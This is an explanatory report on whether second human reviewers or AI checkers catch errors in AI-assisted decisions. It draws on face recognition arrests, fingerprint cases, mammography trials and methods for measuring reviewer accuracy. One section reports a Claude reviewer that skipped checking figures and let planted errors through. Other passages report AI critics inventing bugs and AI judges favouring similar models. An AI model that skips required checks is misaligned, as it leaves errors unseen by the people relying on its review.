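Woodruff sued the detective and lost in August 2025. The court held that she hadn't shown that the warrant lacked probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds for an arrest. It did not decide whether the face recognition search had tainted the identification, because Woodruff's side declined to adopt that argument. The case therefore sets no precedent on whether two reviewers are enough. But the judge called the ACLU's points about the technology compelling, including its evidence that human review may fail to catch the software's errors or make them worse.

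### What changed after the settlement

Detroit first responded by adding a rule that two commanding officers must approve in writing any arrest or warrant request that follows from a face recognition lead. The Detroit Police Department introduced the rule in August 2023 in its *Transmittal of Written Directive*.

The larger changes came in June 2024, when the city settled Williams's lawsuit. The agreement, attached to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024), bars police from arresting someone based only on a search result and a lineup. They need other reliable evidence, such as DNA or phone records. A supervisor must also confirm there is independent evidence against a suspect before a witness sees the suspect's photo.

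Detroit's settlement kept the two examiners and the supervisor but requires them to record more, including anything about the picture that makes a match less reliable and how many other photos of the candidate the database holds. Lineups must be double-blind, which means the officer who shows the photos doesn't know which one is the suspect's, so that the officer can't influence the witness's choice. The settlement doesn't require the second examiner to work without knowing the first one's choice, although that knowledge may influence the second examiner's judgment.

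Police also use the technology far less now:

| Year | Searches | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 115 requests | 60% gave a possible match |
| 2024 | 28 | not reported |
| 2025 | 9 | 1 gave a lead |
| 2026, to 15 February | 0 | none |

The first two rows come from BridgeDetroit, and the others from the Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025 and 2026). BridgeDetroit reports that the 2025 figure was 91 percent lower than in 2023, which implies about 100 searches in 2023. The department attributes the fall to the new rules.

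Fewer searches mean fewer chances to arrest the wrong person, even if examiners are no better than before at rejecting lookalikes. The drop from 60 percent to about 11 percent is so large that it is unlikely to be chance. It may mean that examiners have become stricter, that detectives now use face recognition only when they have nothing better than a bad picture, or both.

Little other evidence helps settle the question. The department told BridgeDetroit that it has no figures on how often searches led to arrests or convictions, so nobody can say how many crimes have gone unsolved because of the new rules either. The settlement also required an audit of past cases in which an arrest or warrant followed a face recognition lead. The department said in 2026 that it had finished the audit but didn't immediately provide a summary of the findings.

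### Fingerprint examiners had the same problem

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed 191 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent an image of it to the FBI, whose computer returned 20 candidates. An FBI examiner identified the print as that of the fourth candidate, Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second examiner verified the identification, and a unit chief reviewed it and agreed.

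Spanish police told the FBI in April that their own comparison was negative, but the FBI stood by its result and arrested Mayfield in May. A court-appointed defence expert also concluded that the print was Mayfield's. On the same day, after Mayfield had spent two weeks in custody, Spanish police announced that the print belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud.

The US Justice Department's inspector general later found that the two prints were unusually similar, and that searching such a huge database had made the computer more likely to find a confusing lookalike. The FBI's verifier also knew that a colleague had already made an identification. Four people agreed, but all had started from the same close resemblance, and the last three knew what someone before them had concluded.

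In a 2011 study by Bradford Ulery and colleagues, 169 fingerprint examiners worked separately, each comparing about 100 pairs of prints. To make the test realistic, the researchers searched the FBI's database for similar prints from different people. Five examiners made six false identifications between them, an error rate of 0.1 percent. Wrongly concluding that two prints came from different people was much more common, at 7.5 percent, and 85 percent of the examiners did so at least once.

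No two examiners made the same false identification. Five of the six false identifications were on pairs that most other examiners correctly judged to come from different people. The researchers concluded that independent re-examination would have caught all the false identifications and most of the wrong exclusions.

This result is encouraging for two-person rules, because the examiners in the study also faced lookalikes found by a computer. Two examiners who see the same candidate won't necessarily make the same mistake if each reaches a conclusion alone. But six errors are few to generalise from, and the examiners knew it was a test. Face examiners also make far more mistakes than fingerprint examiners do, so there is a greater chance that two of them will make the same one.

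The order of a computer's candidate list can influence a fingerprint examiner even when the examiner sees no verdict. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which researchers secretly shuffled the computer's results before giving them to examiners, who spent more time on whichever print was at the top. A blinded second reviewer should therefore get the candidates in a different order from the first reviewer.

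### Groups with a single AI adviser

In a 2023 experiment by Chun-Wei Chiang, Zhuoran Lu and colleagues, people working alone or in groups judged whether defendants would reoffend, with advice from an AI. The groups followed the AI more than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong. When groups did overturn a wrong recommendation, they were more confident than individuals who did so. The groups' decisions were also fairer by one measure, which compares accuracy across different groups of defendants.

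The participants weren't judges, and they discussed each case, so the experiment tested a committee rather than two separate checks. Still, it gives an organisation reason to doubt that discussion will make two reviewers more critical of the AI. If both have already read the same risk score, each may treat the other's agreement as new evidence that the score is right.

A second opinion can also make people trust the AI less. In 2024 Zhuoran Lu, Dakuo Wang and Ming Yin published three experiments in which people saw an AI's recommendation, sometimes with a second opinion. When the second opinion always appeared next to the recommendation, people followed the AI less often when it was wrong but also rejected it more often when it was right.

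This looks like a change in how readily people objected, with little gain in their ability to tell good advice from bad. Lu and colleagues had somewhat better results when people could choose when to ask for a peer's opinion. In some cases, these people followed the AI's mistakes less often without rejecting more of its good advice. Westbrook's nurses made fewer errors when they double-checked doses by choice, perhaps because they too could judge when a second opinion would help. But Article 14(5) doesn't let reviewers decide whether a second check is needed, because a confident first reviewer may be the one who most needs it.

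### What Article 14(5) can achieve without blinding

If "separately verified" only means that two people each click "confirm", the rule will still prevent some errors. A second person can notice that someone has uploaded the wrong photo, or see a scar that the first person overlooked. Either person can stop the match, and the record will show who approved it. In the invented example above, adding a second reviewer who had seen the verdict reduced the share of false matches that got through from 37 to 25 percent.

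The rule will do much less to prevent errors involving close lookalikes, which matter most because they are the errors a good search engine is most likely to produce. Detroit had a second examiner and a manager, and the FBI had a verifier and a unit chief. Two such confirmations are closer to one piece of evidence that two people have looked at, so police and courts would be wrong to count them as two.

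An organisation can follow a stricter reading of the two-person rule without waiting for a court to require it. It could give the second reviewer the original picture and the whole candidate list in a new order, without showing the scores or which face the first reviewer chose. The second reviewer could also answer "none of these". Both reviewers would have to pick the same face before anyone acted on it.

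Suppose, in another invented example, that the real person is missing from a list, and that the first reviewer wrongly picks someone from 30 percent of such lists. If the second reviewer only has to confirm the choice and does so two times in three, 20 percent of the lists produce a false lead. Now suppose the second reviewer chooses without seeing the first reviewer's choice, wrongly picks someone from half of the lists the first reviewer got wrong, and picks the same face in half of those cases. Then 7.5 percent of the lists produce a false lead. However, the two reviewers would also fail to agree on some true matches, and the second review would take longer.

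Blinding can't help if one lookalike stands out so clearly that both reviewers choose that person. Someone then has to check evidence outside the picture, such as where the person was at the time. Detroit's requirement for other evidence therefore probably protects people better than another reviewer's approval would.

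## Can another AI take the second reviewer's place?

An organisation can get a second opinion by running another AI system on each case and having people review only the cases where the two systems disagree. The most thorough tests of this come from breast screening, because many programmes have two people read every mammogram and struggle to find enough readers.

### One reader for most women, two for the riskiest

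The first randomised trial was MASAI, which enrolled about 106,000 women in south-west Sweden in 2021 and 2022. For half of them, two radiologists read the mammograms without AI. For the other half, an AI system scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*). The radiologists in the AI group saw the score. For scores of 8 or more, the system also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists saw only after a first look without the marks.

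The counts of cancers and readings below come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The other results come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
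| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

AI-supported reading caught a larger share of cancers (higher sensitivity) without wrongly flagging more healthy women (no lower specificity), and it needed 44 percent fewer readings. Lång and colleagues estimate that it would have saved one radiologist 4.6 months of work on the first 80,000 women.

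The result for interval cancers is less certain. The data are compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more with AI, which narrowly meets the trial's target of ruling out a 20 percent increase. This uncertainty matters because some of the extra cancers found at screening may have been harmless. The AI group had 68 cancers that hadn't spread beyond the milk ducts and the other group had 45, though about half of the extra ones were of the most worrying grade.

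MASAI added AI and removed most of the second readings at the same time. No group had both AI and two radiologists for every woman, so the trial can't show what the second reader would still have added. The interim analysis of 80,000 women gives some idea. Only 7 percent of the women in the AI group had a score of 10, but they had 208 of the 244 cancers found, and the trial kept the second reader for them.

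The other 36 cancers were among 36,815 women whose mammograms were each read by one radiologist. If second readers had found another 13 percent, as they did in the Netherlands, they would have added about five cancers, with more than 7,000 extra readings for each. In the Netherlands, each additional cancer took about 1,200 readings. The gain might be larger, because in earlier studies more than half of all interval cancers had scores below 10, and a low score may reassure a radiologist who is reading alone.

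MASAI also compared AI support with a fairly weak form of double reading. In this part of Sweden, the second reader can see the first reader's assessment, so the second reading wasn't independent. The trial doesn't show that AI support would do as well against two radiologists who read separately. It also took place at a single reading centre, with one AI product and mostly experienced radiologists.

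### AI on top of two radiologists

The German PRAIM study kept both radiologists and let each choose whether to use AI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) compared 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the AI with 201,079 for whom neither did. The AI labelled more than half of the examinations "normal". If a radiologist cleared an examination that the AI rated as highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert prompted them to look again at a marked area.

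With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women after statistical adjustment, compared with 5.7 without it, and they recalled about the same share of women. The raw figures were 6.4 and 6.0, so most of the difference depends on the adjustment. Some radiologists had used the AI software for examinations it labelled normal and switched to other software for the rest, which moved cancers into the group without AI.

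The safety net shows more directly what the AI contributed. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have gone unnoticed, although the other radiologist might have caught some. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in examinations that the AI had labelled normal. The researchers could not yet tell how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts had flagged real cancers.

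PRAIM supports adding an AI check after a person has decided, but it can't show whether the second radiologist is still necessary, because two radiologists read every woman's examination. The researchers calculated that if nobody had read the examinations labelled normal, detection would still have been 17 percent higher than without AI. This assumes that radiologists would read the remaining examinations as they did in the study.

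### AI as an independent reader

The AI could also do the second reader's job on every mammogram. Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, simulated this with 275,900 past examinations from the UK and Hungary. They combined the first reader's actual decision with the AI's. In the UK, sensitivity fell slightly, from 86.1 to 83.9 percent, and recalls stayed the same. The share of cases that needed arbitration rose from 3.3 to 12.3 percent, but the total human workload still fell by 30 to 45 percent.

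The simulation still relied on the second reader, though. When the AI and the first reader disagreed, it used the arbitrator's original decision or, if there had been no arbitration, the second reader's. If both readers had originally cleared a woman, the simulation cleared her even when the AI flagged her. The AI flagged 111 of the 373 interval cancers, compared with 26 for the first reader, but the simulated process recalled only 27 of those 111 women. Real arbitrators might have given the AI's result more weight.

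*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested this on past mammograms from two London centres, with 22 readers working in pairs to settle disagreements. Before arbitration, the first reader or the AI had flagged about a third of the cancers that were found only later, between screenings or at the next one. After arbitration, 8 to 9 percent of these cancers were still flagged, compared with under 6 percent with two human readers, so arbitration removed most of the AI's advantage.

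Arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer. They had some reason to, because the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases that the researchers could check. Overall accuracy was about the same as with two human readers. The number of first and second readings halved, but arbitrations rose by 22 percent at one centre and 142 percent at the other, which had previously arbitrated only disagreements.

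The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study tested an independent AI reader on current patients. One radiologist plus AI found 261 cancers, while two radiologists found 250, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the radiologists read without seeing the AI's results.

AI can replace a reader partly because it misses different cancers. In *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, a Danish study of 249,402 examinations, the AI and the first readers each caught about 1,290 of 2,033 cancers. The AI caught 126 interval cancers and the first readers 39, but the first readers caught more of the cancers that screening had found. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because interval cancers are by definition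 those the human readers did not act on.

Which reader the AI replaces also matters. In another Danish simulation, *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, second readers were more experienced and more accurate than first readers, so replacing them was likely to result in more missed cancers than replacing first readers.

Some researchers in PRAIM, in the 275,900-examination simulation and in the London study worked for companies that sell or develop the AI systems. MASAI had public and charitable funding.

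### When the AI goes first

An organisation could instead let the AI make the first reading and have a person check it. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) gave four radiologists first readings by either an AI or a colleague. The odds that the radiologists would correct a wrong first reading were about twice as high if it came from the AI. They also corrected more errors when they knew the source of the first reading.

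The radiologists' final decisions were still less accurate after an AI reading, at 80.8 percent compared with 85.0 percent, because the AI raised more false alarms and the radiologists didn't remove enough of them. The set contained 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer, so these figures don't apply to ordinary screening. But they show that greater scepticism may not make up for a worse first reading.

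Giving both readers the same AI can also reduce the benefit of having two. In the experiment by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, pairs of radiologists who discussed their disagreements found 81 percent of cancers without AI and 75 percent with it. With AI, they also cleared 86 percent of healthy women, up from 67 percent, which might justify missing more cancers in a programme with too many false alarms.

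### Why a checker needs different errors

Suppose the bank's AI gets 500 of 10,000 loan decisions wrong, and a second AI deciding the same cases also gets 500 wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 25 cases. They disagree on 950, and if a loan officer settles all of those correctly, 25 wrong decisions remain. If the two AIs share 300 errors, they disagree on only 400 cases, and 300 wrong decisions remain even if the officer settles all 400 correctly.

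The second AI is equally accurate in both versions, so a bank choosing a checker has to test it on the first AI's mistakes as well as measure its accuracy. The bank also needs the officer, because when two equally accurate AIs disagree, each is right half the time.

Language models share many errors. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 of them. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Models that picked at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when the models came from different companies.

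Shashwat Goel and colleagues, also in 2025, found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model used as a judge gives higher scores to models similar to itself. Newer models have replaced most of those in both studies, so the exact figures may have changed. A better checker can still catch more errors in total, but buying it from a different company doesn't guarantee that its mistakes will be independent of the first model's.

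The same pattern appears when language models review scientific papers. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.49 between the scores of different AI reviewers, but only 0.15 between AI and human scores. Nobody knows the correct scores, so the AI reviewers may have agreed because they judged the papers well. But when another model rewrote the papers, mostly changing their style, the AI scores rose by 0.45 points on average. A well-phrased letter that sways a bank's lending AI may therefore also sway a second AI that checks the decision.

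### Critics that find errors and invent them

A language model can also point out possible errors and leave the decision to a person. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise computer code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it reported some bugs that didn't exist. People who worked with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer that didn't exist.

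Baumann and colleagues describe a similar result from AAAI, an AI conference that supplied AI-written reviews alongside human ones in 2026. Survey participants preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors, but also judged them more likely to dwell on minor points and to contain technical errors of their own. A loan officer would have to spend time dismissing each error the AI invented, and could wrongly override a decision because of one.

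Such a critic could still make human checks much cheaper. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated second checks of decisions about American food benefits. Under the main assumptions, choosing cases by a statistical risk score alone cost about seven times as much as combining the score with AI flags for specific discrepancies. The simulation assumed that the AI would flag 80 percent of the errors visible in the file and that 80 percent of its flags would be right. Nobody has shown that an AI achieves this on real benefit files, and the AI can't flag income from a job that the applicant never mentioned.

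### An AI reviewer that stopped checking

An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, but it can still skip checks. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had one Claude model review short financial briefs that another had drafted. Each brief had nine figures, and Lijo made one figure wrong in some of the briefs. The reviewer could look up the true figures one at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes of work and each missed error as 10 hours.

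In one experiment, 30 percent of the drafts contained an error. When the instructions gave that rate, no errors got through. When they gave the rate as 3 percent, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and three quarters of the errors got through, leaving a wrong figure in 22.5 percent of the briefs. The reviewer corrected every wrong figure that its lookups exposed.

A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model wrote that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing. People in the experiments similarly checked less after a partner who seemed reliable, although here the model was following the costs in its instructions. A bank can avoid the problem by requiring the AI to check every figure instead of letting it decide whether checking is worthwhile.

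Lijo tested only one reviewer model, and used planted errors. A model may easily spot a figure that a researcher has changed but repeat a mistake that another model makes naturally. The drafting model made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, so the experiment couldn't test whether the reviewer would miss such mistakes. In a separate comparison, drafting and reviewing cost 2.2 times as much as having the stronger model write the briefs alone, and no errors got through with either method.

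### Mixed groups of people and AI

Combining separate answers from people and AI avoids some of these problems. In *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics*, Kurvers, Nuzzolese and colleagues (2023) first built a way to merge written diagnoses automatically. They used cases from the same online platform as Barnett and colleagues, whose method favoured groups because it merged different names for the right diagnosis but not for wrong ones. With names merged for both, one person had the right diagnosis among their top three in 46 percent of cases, and ten people together had it in 76 percent.

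In 2025 Nikolas Zöller, Kurvers and colleagues added five language models to groups of doctors, using more than 2,000 written cases. The mixed groups were more accurate than single doctors, single models, groups of only doctors or groups of only models. The researchers attribute this to doctors and models making different kinds of error, since a doctor often knew the answer when the models failed.

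The doctors and models answered separately and a computer combined their answers, so no answer could influence another. In ordinary AI review, the reviewer sees the AI's recommendation first and may follow it. The cases were also written summaries that gave everyone the same facts, whereas a doctor with a real patient can ask more questions.

### Is a second person still worth having?

People need someone who can explain a decision, answer for it and change it. Lång and colleagues argue similarly that a radiologist should make the final decision on whether to recall a woman. But this justifies keeping only one person, and the GDPR's right to human intervention also requires only one. Adding a second may even blur responsibility, as it did when people monitored the simulated chemical plant together and each checked less.

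A second person is more useful for hearing an appeal if they had no part in the original decision. If two officers have already agreed to refuse a loan, the bank may have to send the appeal to a third. If one officer and an AI made the decision, a second officer can hear the appeal without having to defend an earlier opinion.

The best reason to keep a second person in routine review is that people and AI make different errors, but this helps only if the person forms their own opinion. If the second person would only check an answer they had already been shown, an AI checker that makes different errors could well catch more mistakes at a lower cost.

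The screening trials can't show whether an AI could replace a bank's second reviewer, because the selective labels problem hides many of the bank's errors. Article 14(5) of the AI Act requires two people to check face matches, so an organisation could add an AI checker but not replace either person with it.

Where the law allows it, a bank could run a second AI on every file and have a second officer review only the files on which the AIs disagree and those with the most at stake, without seeing the earlier answers. This would use the second officer's time well, but that officer would never see an ordinary file on which both AIs made the same mistake. If the mistake is a refusal and the first officer also misses it, the bank may find out only when the applicant appeals.

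## How can a reviewer's errors and bias be measured?

A bank that has a loan officer check its AI's decisions needs to know what share of the AI's errors the officer misses and what share of its correct decisions the officer wrongly overrides. To calculate either, the bank has to know which of the AI's decisions were wrong. If it knew that for every file, it wouldn't need a reviewer. Every practical measure works around this problem but misses some errors.

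### Override rates

The override rate is the easiest measure to obtain, because the bank's software already records it. In *Human review*, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, tells organisations to log each override and the reasons for it.

The override rate limits the share of the AI's errors that a reviewer could have caught. Suppose the AI gets 5 percent of decisions wrong and a reviewer overrides 2 percent. In 1,000 files, that makes 50 errors and 20 overrides. If every override was right, the reviewer caught 20 of the 50 errors, or 40 percent. But the override rate would be the same if all 20 were wrong, in which case the reviewer caught no errors and replaced 20 correct decisions with wrong ones.

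A reviewer who overrides more decisions than the AI got wrong must have changed some correct ones. If only 50 of the 1,000 decisions were wrong, an officer who overrides 120 must have changed at least 70 correct decisions.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) recommends comparing each reviewer's override rate with the AI's measured error rate, and argues that someone who never overrides an AI that makes errors isn't really reviewing. This comparison is fair only over many cases. If the AI errs on 1 percent of files, a batch of 50 will contain no errors about 60 percent of the time. The bank also needs the AI's error rate on the files each officer receives, since an officer who gets the difficult applications should override more often.

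### Agreement with colleagues

A bank might instead check how often an officer's decisions match those of colleagues on the same files. The raw agreement rate is nearly useless when overrides are rare, because two officers who each override 2 percent of decisions at random will still agree on 96 percent of files. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance, so these two officers would score zero.

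No such correction can distinguish agreement on the right answer from agreement on the wrong one. If nine officers have learned to count a one-off redundancy payment as salary, and a tenth correctly leaves it out, the tenth will have the lowest agreement score in the office. If the bank then retrains its lowest scorers, it will teach that officer to make the same mistake as the others.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three leading AI models from different companies as judges of other models' answers. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but all three made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Anyone who graded one of these models by its agreement with the other two would have marked those shared errors as correct.

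Disagreement between officers is more useful because it sets a minimum for their combined error rates. If two officers reach opposite decisions on a yes-or-no question with a correct answer, one of them is wrong. So if they disagree on 12 percent of files, their two error rates must add up to at least 12 percent. The bank can also send an officer the same file twice, some months apart, and a changed answer shows noise within one reviewer. Both checks work without known answers, but they can't detect a bias that all the officers share.

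### Seeded cases

Airports test their security staff with seeded cases. A system called threat image projection inserts pre-recorded X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives into the X-ray images of passengers' bags. It records the screener's hit rate, the share of these fake threats that the screener finds. The screener learns after each one that it was a test. At many European airports, screeners whose hit rate is too low must take extra training and pass a test before they can work again, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*.

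The hit rate is meaningful only if screeners can't tell the fake threats from real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 of the test images, and 34 percent looked unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, it was in an implausible place, such as a gun on top of a small purse. When the software had placed the threat among loose items in a tray, 65 percent of the images looked unrealistic, compared with 8 percent when it had placed the threat in a bag.

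Screeners at that airport found 88 percent of the fake threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues think hit rates probably overestimate the share of real threats screeners would find, because unrealistic images are generally easier to spot. But screeners with higher hit rates also do better on a separate certification test, so the measure still seems to rank them sensibly.

Loan officers could recognise a seeded file too, perhaps because the applicant has no history with any branch or because the same invented employer appears repeatedly. Ghanem recommends keeping test cases secret and replacing them regularly. The ICO suggests "mystery shopping" exercises in which the organisation gives reviewers misleading information to check that their input is meaningful.

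A test measures only the kinds of error it contains, even if reviewers can't tell it from real work. In the experiments reported in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), volunteers searched for two different letters, and seeded cases helped them find mainly the letter that appeared more often in those cases. A bank that seeds only misplaced decimal points will learn how well its officers find those, but not how well they find other errors.

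The seeded errors may also be easier to catch than the AI's own. To check this, Ghanem proposes dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the AI's own errors by their miss rate on errors that someone planted independently. If an officer misses 20 percent of the planted errors but 50 percent of the AI's own, the ratio is 2.5, and the seeded test makes the officer look much better than they are. Ghanem proposes the ratio for software checks and has not tested it on people.

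To calculate that ratio, the bank needs some of the AI's real errors. It can collect them from successful appeals and detailed audits, and reuse them as seeded cases. The test will still leave out errors that nobody has noticed, which are probably the hardest to catch.

### Finding errors or just objecting more

Judging reviewers by hit rate alone rewards them for raising too many alarms, since a screener who stopped every bag would find every threat. A bank should therefore also mix in test files where the AI's decision is known to be correct and count how often the officer changes it.

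Signal detection theory combines the two results. It separates a reviewer's *sensitivity*, or ability to tell errors from correct outputs, from their *criterion*, or how much evidence they need before they object. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues for applying this distinction to human oversight of AI, because two groups of reviewers can perform equally well overall while making different kinds of error. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is

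*d′* = *z*(share of errors caught) − *z*(share of correct outputs wrongly overridden)

where *z* converts a percentage into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve.

Suppose one officer catches 60 percent of the AI's errors and wrongly overrides 2 percent of its correct decisions, while another catches 80 percent and wrongly overrides 7 percent. Both have a *d′* of about 2.3, so they are about equally good at telling errors from correct decisions, but the second overrides the AI more readily. If the AI gets 500 of 10,000 decisions wrong, the bank is left with 390 wrong decisions after the first officer's review and 765 after the second's, so a bank that measured only the share of errors caught would rate the second officer higher despite the larger number of wrong decisions.

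### What later outcomes hide

Some decisions eventually prove right or wrong. A borrower repays or defaults, and a released defendant returns to court or doesn't. These outcomes come from real cases, so reviewers can't recognise them as tests, but the bank sees only some of them:

| AI recommends | Officer decides | Does the bank learn whether the applicant would repay? |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | Yes |
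| Approve | Refuse (override) | No |
| Refuse | Approve (override) | Yes |
| Refuse | Refuse | No |

This is the selective labels problem, which also complicated the study of bail judges. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes running into it while working with a company that made very small loans. A bank can check an officer's lenient overrides but not the strict ones. It can also find bad loans that the officer should have stopped, but not good customers whom both the AI and the officer wrongly refused. An officer can therefore keep a clean record by refusing every doubtful applicant.

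The bank can't safely infer whether refused applicants would have repaid by looking at similar applicants who did get loans. The officer may have refused someone because of a remark on the phone that nobody recorded, so two applicants who look the same in the database may not be the same. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that such unrecorded information further complicates comparing algorithms with human decision-makers. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes another method, which assumes a bad outcome whenever several decision-makers consistently reject a case. A bank that audited its officers this way would count every mistaken refusal they all agreed on as correct.

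Random assignment works better. Suppose a bank sends 1,000 files at random to each of two officers. The lenient officer approves 900 applicants, of whom 828 repay and 72 default. The strict officer approves 800, of whom 744 repay and 56 default. Because the files were assigned at random, each officer should have received about the same number of applicants who would repay a loan. The strict officer therefore turned away about 84 more good customers than the lenient one (828 − 744) and had 16 fewer defaults (72 − 56). The bank can calculate these differences without knowing how many good customers each officer refused.

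The lenient officer is therefore better for the bank unless a default costs more than about five times as much as losing a good customer. With only 1,000 files each, the difference of 16 defaults could easily be chance, but the difference of 84 is too large for that. D'Amour adds that defaults hurt the lender, which can see them, while wrongful refusals hurt the applicants and go unseen.

This reasoning comes from *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), which applies it to a randomised trial of bail decisions made with and without a risk score. When a judge required cash bail, nobody could observe what the person would have done if released without a deposit. The researchers could still compare decisions made with and without the score, but they could not determine exactly how the algorithm would have done alone. In the bank's case, if officers refused 60 people whom the AI would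 have approved, anywhere from none to all 60 might have defaulted, so the bank can calculate only a range for how the AI would have done alone.

Many organisations give difficult cases to their most experienced reviewers instead of assigning cases at random, so those reviewers look worse on every measure. Even when the bank can see outcomes, they are a noisy guide to whether a decision was correct. An applicant with an 8 percent risk of default is below the bank's 10 percent limit, so approval is correct, but about one in twelve such applicants will default.

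### Estimating error rates without known answers

If several reviewers decide the same files separately, a bank can estimate each reviewer's accuracy without knowing any of the right answers. The standard method comes from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), which developed it for medical records, where a patient's true condition may be unknown.

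A simplified version shows why it works. Let *p* be the share of files that an officer gets right, and assume it is the same whether the correct decision is to approve or refuse. Two officers agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, it follows that:

2 × (share of files they agree on) − 1 = (2*p*₁ − 1)(2*p*₂ − 1)

Suppose officers A and B agree on 74 percent of files, A and C on 66 percent, and B and C on 62 percent. The left-hand side is 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24 for the three pairs. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third cancels out B and C and leaves (2*p* − 1)² = 0.64 for A, so A is right 90 percent of the time. The same steps give 80 percent for B and 70 percent for C.

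If the bank had just reviewers A and B, it would know only that they agree on 74 percent of files. Their accuracies could be 90 and 80 percent, for example, or 100 and 74 percent.

The full method estimates two error rates for each reviewer, one for each correct answer, and how common each answer is, so it has two unknowns per reviewer plus one. The data are the shares of cases that show each pattern of answers. Two reviewers can produce four patterns (yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes and no-no), but the four shares must add up to 100 percent, so only three are independent.

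| Reviewers of the same files | Unknowns | Independent numbers in the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |

At least three reviewers are needed because with fewer there are more unknowns than numbers to calculate them from. Each reviewer must also do better than guessing. Otherwise, accuracies of 10, 20 and 30 percent would fit the example above as well as 90, 80 and 70 percent.

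To find the unknowns, a computer can start by treating the majority's answer on each file as correct. It estimates each reviewer's error rates from those answers, then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to reviewers who seem more reliable. It repeats these two steps until the results stop changing.

Two reviewers can be enough if there are two sets of files with different mixes of correct answers, such as files with high and low AI scores. The data then give six numbers for six unknowns, as long as each reviewer has the same error rates in both sets. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) uses this approach. A bank can't use it to test for bias by making men one set and women the other, because that would assume each officer has the same error rates for both.

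### When reviewers follow the same AI

The method depends on independent errors, and reviewers who have all seen the same AI recommendation probably don't have them. Suppose the AI is right on 80 percent of a set of difficult files. Two officers follow it except for random slips on 5 percent of files. A third ignores it and is right 90 percent of the time, whether or not the AI is right. The two followers agree with each other on 90.5 percent of files, and each agrees with the third officer on 71.6 percent. The formula gives these results:

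| | Actual accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Each officer who follows the AI | 77% | 95% |
| The officer who ignores the AI | 90% | 74% |

The method has treated the AI's recommendation as the truth and measured how closely each officer follows it, so it ranks the best reviewer last. The bank could not detect this mistake from the officers' answers, because they fit perfectly with the false assumption that the AI's recommendations are correct.

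Knowing each reviewer's true error rates wouldn't fully solve the problem. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives an example with three reviewers in which every error rate is known correctly, but ignoring the link between their errors leads to near-certainty about the wrong answer.

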